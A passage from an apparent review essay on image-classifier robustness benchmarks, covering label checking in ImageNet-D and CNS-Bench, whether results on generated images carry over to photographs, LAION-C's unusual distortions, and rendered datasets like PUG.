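If the figure means that most workers rejected about 9% of the images, the effect on the published scores is small. Leaving out those images would raise ResNet-101's accuracy from 12.6% to 13.9%. Better models would be affected more, because a model that recognized every valid image would still score only about 91%.

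The control images catch careless workers but do not test fine judgement, because someone who accepts anything vaguely similar to the named object can still tell a ladle from a chair and so pass the check.

#### Is anything that works as a ladle a ladle?

Asking workers about an object's use makes sense because people define many household objects partly by what they are for, and an unusual material can make a familiar object hard to recognize. A worker who hesitates to call a strange metal bag a backpack may still see that it has straps and could carry books.

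But many objects that aren't ladles, such as a mug or a small saucepan, can also scoop soup. One of the paper's examples is a painted ladle that CLIP labels as a mixing bowl. A deep bowl with a handle might reasonably be called either, and ImageNet has a class for each.

Both questions ask only whether the prompt's label is acceptable, not whether it is better than the label the models predicted. ImageNet's original annotation had the same weakness. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out that a model can be marked wrong for a correct description that differs from the official label. The problem is worse in ImageNet-D because its makers selected images for which models predict another label. Workers could instead have chosen between the prompt's class and the models' prediction, or answered "both" or "neither". Publishing the answers to the two questions separately would also let testers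 leave out objects that pass only because of their possible use.

### CNS-Bench's automatic filter

Dünkel and colleagues had too many generated images to check by hand. Their filter uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For a picture of a fox in snow, it calculates four similarities:

1. between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for the text "a picture of a fox";
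2. between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for the same text with "in heavy snow" added;
3. between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for its version without snow;
4. between DINOv2's vectors for the same two pictures.

The filter discards a picture if at least two of the four tests classify it as out-of-class. The last two tests are useful because CLIP sometimes fails to match an unusual picture with the right words. Dünkel and colleagues set each test's threshold to remove more than 90% of the out-of-class images. The filter uses no models trained on ImageNet's labels because the benchmark is meant to test such models.

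The filter was evaluated on the snow and cartoon-style pictures described above. Automatic tests accepted the easy ones, and two people labelled each of the remaining 2,700 or so. A picture counted as out-of-class if either person said it did not show its intended class.

The four-test filter removed 88% of the out-of-class images, slightly fewer than the 90% that a filter based on CLIP's text similarity alone removed. But it wrongly discarded only 12% of the valid images, against 36% for CLIP alone. The overall accuracies of the two filters (88% and 65%) imply that only about 4% of the evaluated images were out-of-class. In a pool of 10,000 images with that share, the filters would leave the following:

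| Filter | Out-of-class images left | Valid images left | Out-of-class share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 400 | 9,600 | 4.0% |
| CLIP alone | 40 | 6,144 | 0.6% |
| Four tests | 48 | 8,448 | 0.6% |

CLIP alone discards about 2,300 more valid images without leaving a cleaner set.

#### Why discarding valid images makes models look robust

The valid images that the filter discards tend to be harder to classify than those it keeps. If CLIP barely detects a fox in a picture, other models are also likely to misclassify the picture. Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 valid images, and a filter discards 360 of the 1,000, including 150 of the 200 that the classifier got wrong. Filtering then raises the same classifier's measured accuracy from 80% to 92%.

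Dünkel and colleagues observed this effect with a ResNet-50. As the nuisance became stronger, the model's accuracy fell less on images filtered by CLIP alone than on images that people had checked. On unfiltered images, it fell more than on the human-checked images, because out-of-class images counted as errors. With the four-test filter, the accuracy curve was close to the one for human-checked images.

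Some bias probably remains, because the benchmark includes a series of six images only if the filter accepts the images at all severities. This rule partly explains why fewer than half of the 420,000 generated images were kept, and it favours objects that stay recognizable under the heaviest snow.

The filter may also favour CLIP and DINOv2, which are among the models tested on the benchmark. The filter is more likely to discard images that greatly change DINOv2's vector, and those images are more likely to make a DINOv2 classifier fail. Both models gained on their competitors at high severity, and the filter could account for part of that gain. Comparing the models on the human-labelled images would show how much of the gain is due to the filter.

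The published error rates may be somewhat too low, because Dünkel and colleagues appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same labelled images they used to measure those rates. The images also cover only two of the benchmark's 14 shifts, so the filter could work less well on others, such as tattoos or sandstorms.

#### The user study

Dünkel and colleagues then had two people check each of 300 random images from the finished benchmark. Three images, or 1%, were out-of-class. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3%, and it is probably higher at the strongest severities.

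An out-of-class rate of 1% does little harm in CNS-Bench because the benchmark also keeps the images that models classify correctly, so wrong labels can lower a model's overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But if a benchmark kept only shared failures from a pool with the same 1% rate, and 4% of the valid images were shared failures, about 20% of the images it kept would have wrong labels.

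### Vision-language models as label checkers

Newer pipelines often check each image with a vision-language model. *SafeFix* (2025), which generates training images to correct a classifier's weaknesses, uses Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 to determine whether the object has the requested attribute and still fits its label. It keeps an image only if every answer is yes.

In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to check generated images against short statements, such as that a sailboat's bow points left. They then checked 140 images by hand. Gemini had rejected 30 of the 31 wrong images and 10 of the 109 correct ones. Both error rates are lower than those of either CNS-Bench filter, but the sample is small, and the statements concern attributes and positions rather than differences between similar classes.

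Checking labels is harder for a robustness benchmark because its objects are meant to look unusual. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested automatic scores of how well an image matches a text. One prompt describes an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the wrong one shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. In such pairs, many of the scores were often higher for the typical but wrong image. A checker with this bias could reject a valid image of a knitted backpack because it doesn't look like a typical backpack.

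To build their own test set, Roy and colleagues kept an image only if two vision-language models both rated it at least 8 out of 10 for matching its description. A person then checked 900 images, half of them accepted and half rejected, and disagreed with 14% of the decisions.

Guo tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on ImageNet photographs. Each model received the definition of the labelled class and some alternatives, and a label counted as wrong only if both models rejected it. The table compares the checkers. For Guo's tests, the last column is calculated from the published precision, which is the share of rejected labels that really were wrong.

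| Checker | Images | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP text similarity | Generated, with snow or cartoon style | 90% | 36% |
| Four CLIP and DINOv2 tests | Generated, with snow or cartoon style | 88% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Generated, checked against a statement | 97% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Random ImageNet photographs | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | ImageNet photographs selected by model failures | 68% | 11% |
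| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | ImageNet-A | 7% | 2% |

The ImageNet-A figure is based on only 14 wrong labels, of which the models detected one. Guo's task is also harder in one respect, because many of ImageNet's errors are confusions between similar species or products, which are harder to notice than a missing backpack. Still, a checker's error rate on one kind of image is a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

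These differences in error rates matter a great deal after selection by failure. In the example with 200 out-of-class images and 392 valid ones, a checker with Gemini's error rates would reduce the share of wrong labels from 34% to about 2%. A checker with the two models' error rates on selected photographs would reduce it only to about 15%.

A checker can also share the weaknesses of the models being tested. In the two-option test by Zhang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 chose the wrong class for 28% of the ImageNet-D images. If they had used its answers to filter the benchmark, they would have discarded those images, and LLaVA-1.5 would have scored 100% on the rest.

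## Whether results on synthetic images carry over to photographs

Results on synthetic images can carry over to photographs in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, a classifier is about as accurate on generated pictures of backpacks in snow as on photographs of backpacks in snow. In the weak sense, its accuracy on the two differs, but classifiers that do better on the generated pictures also do better on the photographs. The weak sense is enough for choosing between classifiers, but not for estimating how often one will fail on photographs.

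### Corruptions and natural shifts

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, adversarial changes and a stylized version of ImageNet's test photographs. For models with special training or extra data, they compared effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts) on synthetic images and on the photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial changes, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reached similar conclusions with the other natural test sets.

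No single synthetic test consistently predicted results on the natural sets. Some corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted them better than the average over all corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or Gaussian blur gained little effective robustness on the natural sets, so the correlation does not mean that making a model robust to a corruption also makes it robust on natural images.

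The correlation of 0.24 is low partly because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 varied so little. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, those that stood out had an effective robustness of only 1 to 2 points. Chance differences make up much of such a small variation, so even a good test would predict it poorly.

### Changes in texture carry over best

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) argued that gains on synthetic tests can carry over. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows error rates for ResNet-50s on these renditions and on ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

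| Training method | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Style transfer, as in Stylized ImageNet | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had the lowest ImageNet-C error in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, and it also has the lowest error here. It hardly changes accuracy on ordinary photographs, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs helped much less, lowering the error to 62.8%.

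Taori and colleagues found the same thing when they added ImageNet-R to their analysis. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on that dataset. The two groups therefore disagree more about how far to generalize from the data than about the data itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found a shift that augmentation did not help with. They trained classifiers to recognize types of business from Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. On storefronts in France, error rates roughly doubled whichever augmentation method they used. French storefronts differ in architecture and design, which adding noise or repainting images does not imitate. The renditions in ImageNet-R differ from photographs mainly in texture and fine detail, which the augmentations change.

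This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble it. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that results on ImageNet-C's artificial blur tracked results on 1,000 blurry photographs they collected from Flickr. The success on ImageNet-R is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, since many of its images show drawings, paintings or toys.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

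If an average over many corruptions predicts natural robustness poorly, a better selection might help. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps:

overlap(c₁, c₂) = ½ · [ G(c₁→c₂) / G(c₂→c₂) + G(c₂→c₁) / G(c₁→c₁) ]

G(c₁→c₂) is the robustness to corruption c₂ that a network gains from training on c₁. If training on noise gives a quarter of the robustness to blur that training on blur gives, and training on blur gives half of the robustness to noise that training on noise gives, then the overlap between noise and blur is the average of the two fractions, 0.375. Negative overlaps count as zero.

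Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar overlaps into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. They then drew 1,000 random sets of corruptions for each of several designs. For 21 models, they correlated the average loss of accuracy on each set with the loss on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

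| Corruptions in the set | Categories covered | Average correlation with natural sets |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.75 |

Selections that cover more categories and include more corruptions are more predictive. Balance matters too. For sets of 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 as some categories came to dominate. These differences are modest, although Laugros and colleagues describe some selections as much more predictive than others. With 21 models, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, but the differences are somewhat more reliable than that suggests because the selections were compared on the same models.

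The best selection of corruptions also depends on the natural test set. The 18-corruption sets predicted losses on ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-C and its companion set ImageNet-P did, with a correlation of 0.71 against 0.57 and 0.44. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P were the better predictors, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 against 0.79.

These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, probably because the two groups measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, which depends on how accurate a model was to begin with. They say their models had similar ordinary accuracies, but the list includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a network with the same kind of training had an error rate of 25.1% on ordinary photographs, against 7.9% for a normal ResNet-50. A model that starts out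 less accurate has less accuracy to lose on every test set, which can make its drops on synthetic and natural images look related.

### How close generated images are to photographs

Generated images might predict results on photographs better than corrupted images do, because a generator can change the whole scene. But generated images also differ from images taken by a camera, which introduces another distribution shift.

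The Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better, puts a number on that shift:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Here μ_r and μ_g are the averages of the vectors that a trained network produces for real and generated images, Σ_r and Σ_g are the matrices that describe how those vectors spread around their averages, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network produced only one number per image, the FID would be the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Means of 3 and 5 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give an FID of 4 + 1 = 5.

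CNS-Bench used learned words for the classes, which lowered the FID between its generated images and ImageNet. On images without snow or cartoon style, they also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 points, to 74%. Without these words, at least 6 points of the classifier's error on such images therefore came from how the generator depicted the classes. A benchmark that compared generated snow scenes with photographs would wrongly attribute those errors to the snow.

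FID compares only averages and spreads, so a lower FID does not make synthetic images equivalent to photographs. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) reports that most classifiers trained for the task could separate real images from diffusion images with over 98% accuracy, even where the two sets were close by FID.

How generated images are selected can affect accuracy more than the generator does. Dünkel and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs scored 91% on the finished benchmark's images without any nuisance. Much of the increase from 74% probably comes from the filter, which removed out-of-class images and some difficult valid ones. Generated pictures of ordinary objects can therefore appear harder or easier than photographs, depending on the filtering.

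### Generated weather against photographed weather

Dünkel and colleagues compared generated weather with real weather using OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten object categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on the collection's 8,627 training photographs and tested it on 500 photographs from the unusual-weather test set. They then used their sliders to generate images of the same ten categories in snow, rain and fog.

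| Weather photographs | Number | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Uncertain | 129 | 66.7% |
| All | 500 | 68.4% |

On the generated images, accuracy stayed around 95% up to a severity of 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog, but was higher than on the photographs at every severity. Accuracy on the photographs was also lowest for fog, but that figure comes from only 24 photographs and has a standard error of about 10 points, so the agreement is weak evidence that the results carry over.

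Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the photographs are harder because they have problems besides weather. Some show only part of the object or are of poor quality, whereas many of the training photographs are cleaner. On this view, the generated images give a more accurate measure of the effect of weather because little else changes in them.

Another explanation is that generated weather is easier for classifiers. The sliders were off for the first 15% of the denoising steps, so each picture began with a layout made for clear weather, an advantage that photographs taken in bad weather don't have. The generator may also draw a stereotyped version of each kind of weather. When Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to identify the weather, its answers were correct for nearly all of the generated images but uncertain for about a quarter of the photographs.

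Both explanations could be partly right. Testing the same ResNet-50 on clear-weather photographs with similar framing and quality would help separate them. If it scored 95% on those, weather would account for most of the loss on the OOD-CV photographs, and the generated weather would be too mild. If it scored 70%, Dünkel and colleagues' explanation would be right. Either way, a developer who relied on the generated images alone would expect an error rate of about 5% in light snow and might see 30% in practice.

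Dünkel and colleagues also offer indirect evidence that their generated images are realistic. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated images and ImageNet photographs, its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R and fell by 2 points on ImageNet. The generated styles must therefore have something in common with real paintings and toys. But DeepAugment with AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by a similar amount, 10.7 points, without any realistic images, so a gain of this size does not show that the generated images are realistic.

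### Fine-tuning on generated images

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment for ImageNet-D. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus either extra ImageNet photographs or "easy" generated images, which all the surrogate models had classified correctly.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
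| Easy generated images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on the generated images raised accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs by 4.61 points, compared with 3.27 for the extra ImageNet photographs. It raised ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, so better general accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the improvement on ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that generated images with varied backgrounds, textures and materials can make a classifier more robust, although the comparison is only fair if the two extra sets were the same size.

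The gain on ImageNet-D was 19.26 points, about four times the gain on ObjectNet. If the network had learned only to handle unusual settings and surfaces, the two gains should have been closer. Part of ImageNet-D's difficulty therefore seems to come from the way Stable Diffusion draws objects, which a network can learn from other Stable Diffusion images.

For a rough estimate, suppose that better handling of nuisances added 5 points on both ImageNet-D and ObjectNet. The other 14 points gained on ImageNet-D would be specific to that set, and would equal about 30% of the ResNet-18's original 47-point gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-D. This estimate could be too high, because the easy images used for training had the same kinds of background, texture and material as the test images, while ObjectNet varies other things, such as the camera angle, that they may not have covered. Testing the fine-tuned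 network on images made from the same prompts by a different generator would show how much of the gain depends on Stable Diffusion's style.

The result also means that scores on a generated benchmark become unreliable once a model has trained on images from the same generator. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) makes the general point that training and testing on data from one generative model gives a biased estimate of the error on real data, and that testing on data from separately trained generators reduces the bias.

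### Newer generators: GenSyn10

For *GenSyn10* (July 2026), Khan, Anwar and Hassan generated 60,000 pictures of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, such as frogs, ships and trucks, using three generators from late 2025: FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. They then shrank the pictures to CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels. The prompts varied the type of object, scene, camera angle, lighting and action, and one in five included a difficulty such as partial occlusion or blur. The table shows results for five of the 17 classifiers they tested, before and after fine-tuning on the generated images.

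| Model | CIFAR-10, before | GenSyn10, before | CIFAR-10, after | GenSyn10, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Swin-Base | 98.83% | 96.86% | 94.50% | 99.79% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.47% | 96.71% | 92.60% | 99.88% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 94.97% | 92.77% | 95.12% | 99.85% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.06% | 86.39% | 62.55% | 98.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.66% | 84.73% | 52.02% | 98.73% |

The best classifiers had learned the ten classes from photographs, yet before fine-tuning they lost only about 2 points on the generated images. The generated images still differ measurably from CIFAR-10, with an FID of 35.17. Networks trained to detect generated images were right at least 97% of the time on images from the three generators, and 79% to 96% of the time on images from a fourth.

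The best classifiers' small losses are encouraging for tests on generated images, but shrinking each picture from 512 to 32 pixels a side removes most of the fine detail, where generated images differ most from photographs. Ten broad classes are also much easier to tell apart than ImageNet's 1,000. The result may not hold for larger images of more specific classes, such as ladles and mixing bowls.

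The last two columns show that success on generated images does not guarantee success on photographs. Fine-tuning raised the ResNet-50's score on the generated images of GenSyn10 to almost perfect but lowered its score on the photographs of CIFAR-10 by over 40 points.

A related problem is that classifiers trained only on generated images are less accurate on photographs than those trained on real images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam et al., 2024) reports that one such ResNet-50 scored 42.89% on ImageNet's photographs, against 80.12% for one trained on real images. A vision transformer trained on 16 million generated images reached 50.96%, while one trained on 1.2 million photographs reached 76.78%. Networks trained on photographs usually handle generated images much better than networks trained on generated images handle photographs, probably because photographs are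 more varied.

### Biases from the generator

A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures what words depict, so a prompt for snow may also change other features, such as giving a fox a thicker coat. Dünkel and colleagues attribute such confounders to biases in CLIP's training data, since Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with a CLIP-type text encoder.

Prompts can also fail in ways that depend on the generator. Khan and colleagues found that HunyuanImage sometimes generated bulls when prompted for bullfrogs, so they had to add scientific names to the prompts.

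The text encoder might also give CLIP models an unfair advantage, because generated images start from a representation of words similar to the one CLIP uses to classify them. CNS-Bench's results for generated images without a nuisance don't show an obvious advantage. CLIP's ResNet-50 misclassified 45% of ImageNet's photographs and 19% of those generated images, while an ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified 28.5% and 10%. Both error rates were about 60% lower on the generated images, although these cover only 100 classes.

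Dünkel and colleagues also tested a classifier built from a diffusion model, which might have had an advantage because another diffusion model generated the test images. Its accuracy fell by an average of 10.6 points under snow and cartoon style, compared with 7 points for an ordinary vision transformer. These two comparisons are evidence against a large, general advantage for models that resemble the generator, but they don't rule out an advantage for particular classes or nuisances.

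### Do models rank in the same order?

Generated images can be easier or harder than photographs and still rank models correctly. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) shows that synthetic and real data can produce the same ranking of models even when their distributions differ. Researchers have to measure whether the rankings agree for a particular benchmark.

*Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) directly tested whether results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. Its generator was trained on CIFAR-10 with a privacy method that limits what the generated images reveal about any one training photograph. Classifiers trained on the generated images ranked similarly on generated and real test images. But the generator was meant to imitate CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, so this test does not cover unusual backgrounds or weather.

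Across 17 classifiers, Khan and colleagues also found a high rank correlation, 0.95, between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on GenSyn10 before fine-tuning. Much of that correlation comes from the difference between networks with and without broader training. Seven of the classifiers came with weights trained for CIFAR-10 and score within about 1.2 points of each other on its photographs. Among these seven, the rank correlation is only about 0.5. The vision transformer, pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, beats DenseNet-121 by less than 1 point on CIFAR-10 but by more than 6 on the generated images.

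ImageNet-D shows a similar pattern when compared with ObjectNet, whose photographs cover the same 113 classes. For the 14 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on both in their main table, the rank correlation is 0.91. But those models fall into three groups that rank in the same order on both sets, with vision-language models first, CLIP models second and ordinary classifiers last. The vision-language models lead partly because they chose between only two answers. Among the seven ordinary classifiers, the rank correlation is 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Selecting ImageNet-D's images by the errors of particular surrogate models may also have affected the order.

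CNS-Bench avoids that kind of selection, but its results for some models also differ from those on real images. ResNet-152 is 10 points more accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet's photographs (81.7% against 71.5%), yet both average 84% on CNS-Bench. On the real renditions in ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-152's error rate was 5 points lower than ResNet-50's. On CNS-Bench, where eight of the 14 shifts are styles like those in ImageNet-R, ResNet-152 scores 1 point lower than ResNet-50. The two papers used differently trained versions of these networks, so their results don't clearly contradict each other.

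Generated benchmarks seem to reflect one large difference between models. CLIP models lose less accuracy than ordinary classifiers as CNS-Bench's nuisances grow stronger, and Radford and colleagues found the same on natural test sets. There is much less evidence that generated images can be used to choose between two similar classifiers. A stronger test would measure the effective robustness of a few dozen models to the same nuisance in generated images and in photographs, and check whether the two sets of results agree.

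## Replacements that do not rely on generative models

Besides generating images, researchers have responded to the weaknesses of the older benchmarks by designing stranger distortions, rendering scenes from 3D models, and paying people to take new photographs.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Web-scale models learn from hundreds of millions of images collected from the internet, many of them blurred, grainy or badly compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues argued that a high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a model can handle types of corruption it did not encounter in training. Their benchmark is named after LAION, a public collection of captioned web images on which many of these models train.

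They gave three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar to such models and LAION-C is not:

1. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures.
2. They compared models on versions of both benchmarks with the same 16 classes. Most models did well on ImageNet-C, while scores on LAION-C were lower and more varied.
3. They measured the FID (lower means more alike), which was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

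The search found such images in LAION but did not measure how common they are. Difficulty is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can also make an image hard by destroying information. Li and colleagues also set the highest severities so that either people or a vision transformer could only guess. The FID is the most direct evidence of novelty, although part of both distances must come from other differences between ImageNet's photographs and web images.

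#### The six distortions

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour |
| Glitched | shifts blocks sideways and misaligns the colours |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes |
| Geometric Shapes | covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes |
| Stickers | covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs |
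| Luminance Checkerboard | changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern |

Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five severities to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 images. They sorted the photographs into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, and removed by hand any that showed objects from more than one class.

The study tested 58 models and 19 people. In each of the 11,400 trials, a person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table shows accuracy for people and for some of the models, all from 2024 or earlier. EVA-G is a very large vision transformer from the same family as EVA-02.

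| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02 (Large) | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
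| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Each person saw only two distortions, so the "best person" row must combine results from several people, each the best of about six.

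A correct answer does not always mean that the model recognized the object. At the highest severity, the stickers cover about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suggest that models use whatever background is still visible. ImageNet-9 counts this reliance on background as a weakness. Li and colleagues also suggest that some models handle covered objects well because their training included filling in missing parts of images. If so, these distortions resembled the training of those models more than that of others.

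#### Can anyone solve it?

To check that the distortions leave enough information to classify the images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Most of the distorted images can therefore be classified, though the network may have learned to use cues that people would not.

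The figures for Stickers are uncertain because they don't match the paper's results by severity, which average about 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after it. Fine-tuning raises accuracy in both sets of figures, but only to 14% at the highest severity, so those images seem to retain little usable information.

LAION-C separates recent models more widely than ImageNet-C does, but the two benchmarks rank models similarly. For 40 models, the rank correlation between them (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models have the same order on both.

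### Does exposure explain the scores?

To test whether a model does well only because its training data contains images similar to the test images, one can remove the similar images and retrain the model. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) does this for several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. The researchers found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, against 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

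Writing s for the cosine similarity between two images' CLIP vectors, they removed a training image x if, for any test drawing t,

s(t, x) > max over x′ in ImageNet of s(t, x′)

Removing 8.3 million of the about 201 million images in CLIP's training data left none that were closer to a test drawing than ImageNet's training photographs are, but CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14% on the drawings.

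This result suggests that CLIP's accuracy does not depend on having trained on images similar to the test images, although the rule removed only the closest matches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found that a training set pruned in this way still held at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and used it to collect 57 million LAION images, almost all of them photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on this set with models trained on a random sample of the same size, using test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

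| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Much of CLIP's skill with drawings comes from having seen many drawings, although it does not need to have seen a particular drawing of a dog, or a near-copy, to recognize it. This makes the argument for LAION-C more plausible, but only by analogy. Neither study removed blurred, noisy or compressed photographs from the training data, which would be the direct test for ImageNet-C.

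Exposure to similar training images seems to matter less for photographs of objects in unusual positions. In the 2023 study, removing the LAION images closest to ObjectNet's photographs lowered CLIP's accuracy on them only from 44.0% to 43.7%.

### Strange images or realistic ones?

LAION-C is designed to contain images unlike anything on the web, so that it measures how well a model handles distortions its training did not prepare it for. ImageNet-D instead collects realistic scenes that models misclassify.

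A harbour authority that needs a classifier to recognize boats in fog has no reason to care whether the classifier saw fog in training, as long as it works. Having seen fog in training becomes a problem when someone treats a good score on fog as evidence that the model will also cope with untested conditions. LAION-C is better suited to predicting performance in untested conditions, but it includes distortions that a harbour camera would not produce, such as mosaics made of other photographs. Its score is useful to the authority only if models that handle unusual distortions also handle unusual scenes, and the results on LAION-C do not establish that they do.

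A generator trained on web images is a poor source of images that are new in LAION-C's sense. Stable Diffusion learned to produce pictures that resemble its training images, which came from the web, as CLIP's did. It can still combine familiar things in new ways, for example by putting a plunger on a badminton court. There may be no photograph of that online, though there are many of plungers and of badminton courts.

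However, new combinations are not necessarily difficult, since CLIP correctly classified nearly all of ImageNet-D's unselected pool. It is also unclear how new the selected images are. Finding each image's closest neighbour in LAION, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for drawings, would help answer that.

### Rendered scenes

Changing the background in an image generator's prompt usually changes the object too. Software that renders pictures from 3D models avoids this because it can use the same model of the object in every scene. *PUG* (2023) describes several image datasets that researchers at Meta and in Montreal made with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. They preferred rendering to generative models partly because generators may ignore parts of a prompt or reproduce their training images.

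One set, PUG: Animals, has 215,040 images, showing 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles. If a classifier recognizes an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background caused the error. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was right 80% of the time on the other 14. When it was trained on only 30, its accuracy on the rest was much lower. The training and test images used the same 3D animal models, so unfamiliar animals can't explain these errors.

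PUG: ImageNet, the set meant for ordinary classifiers, has 88,328 images of 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes. Only one factor varies at a time. The table shows accuracy for four models from 2023 or earlier, averaged over the settings of each factor.

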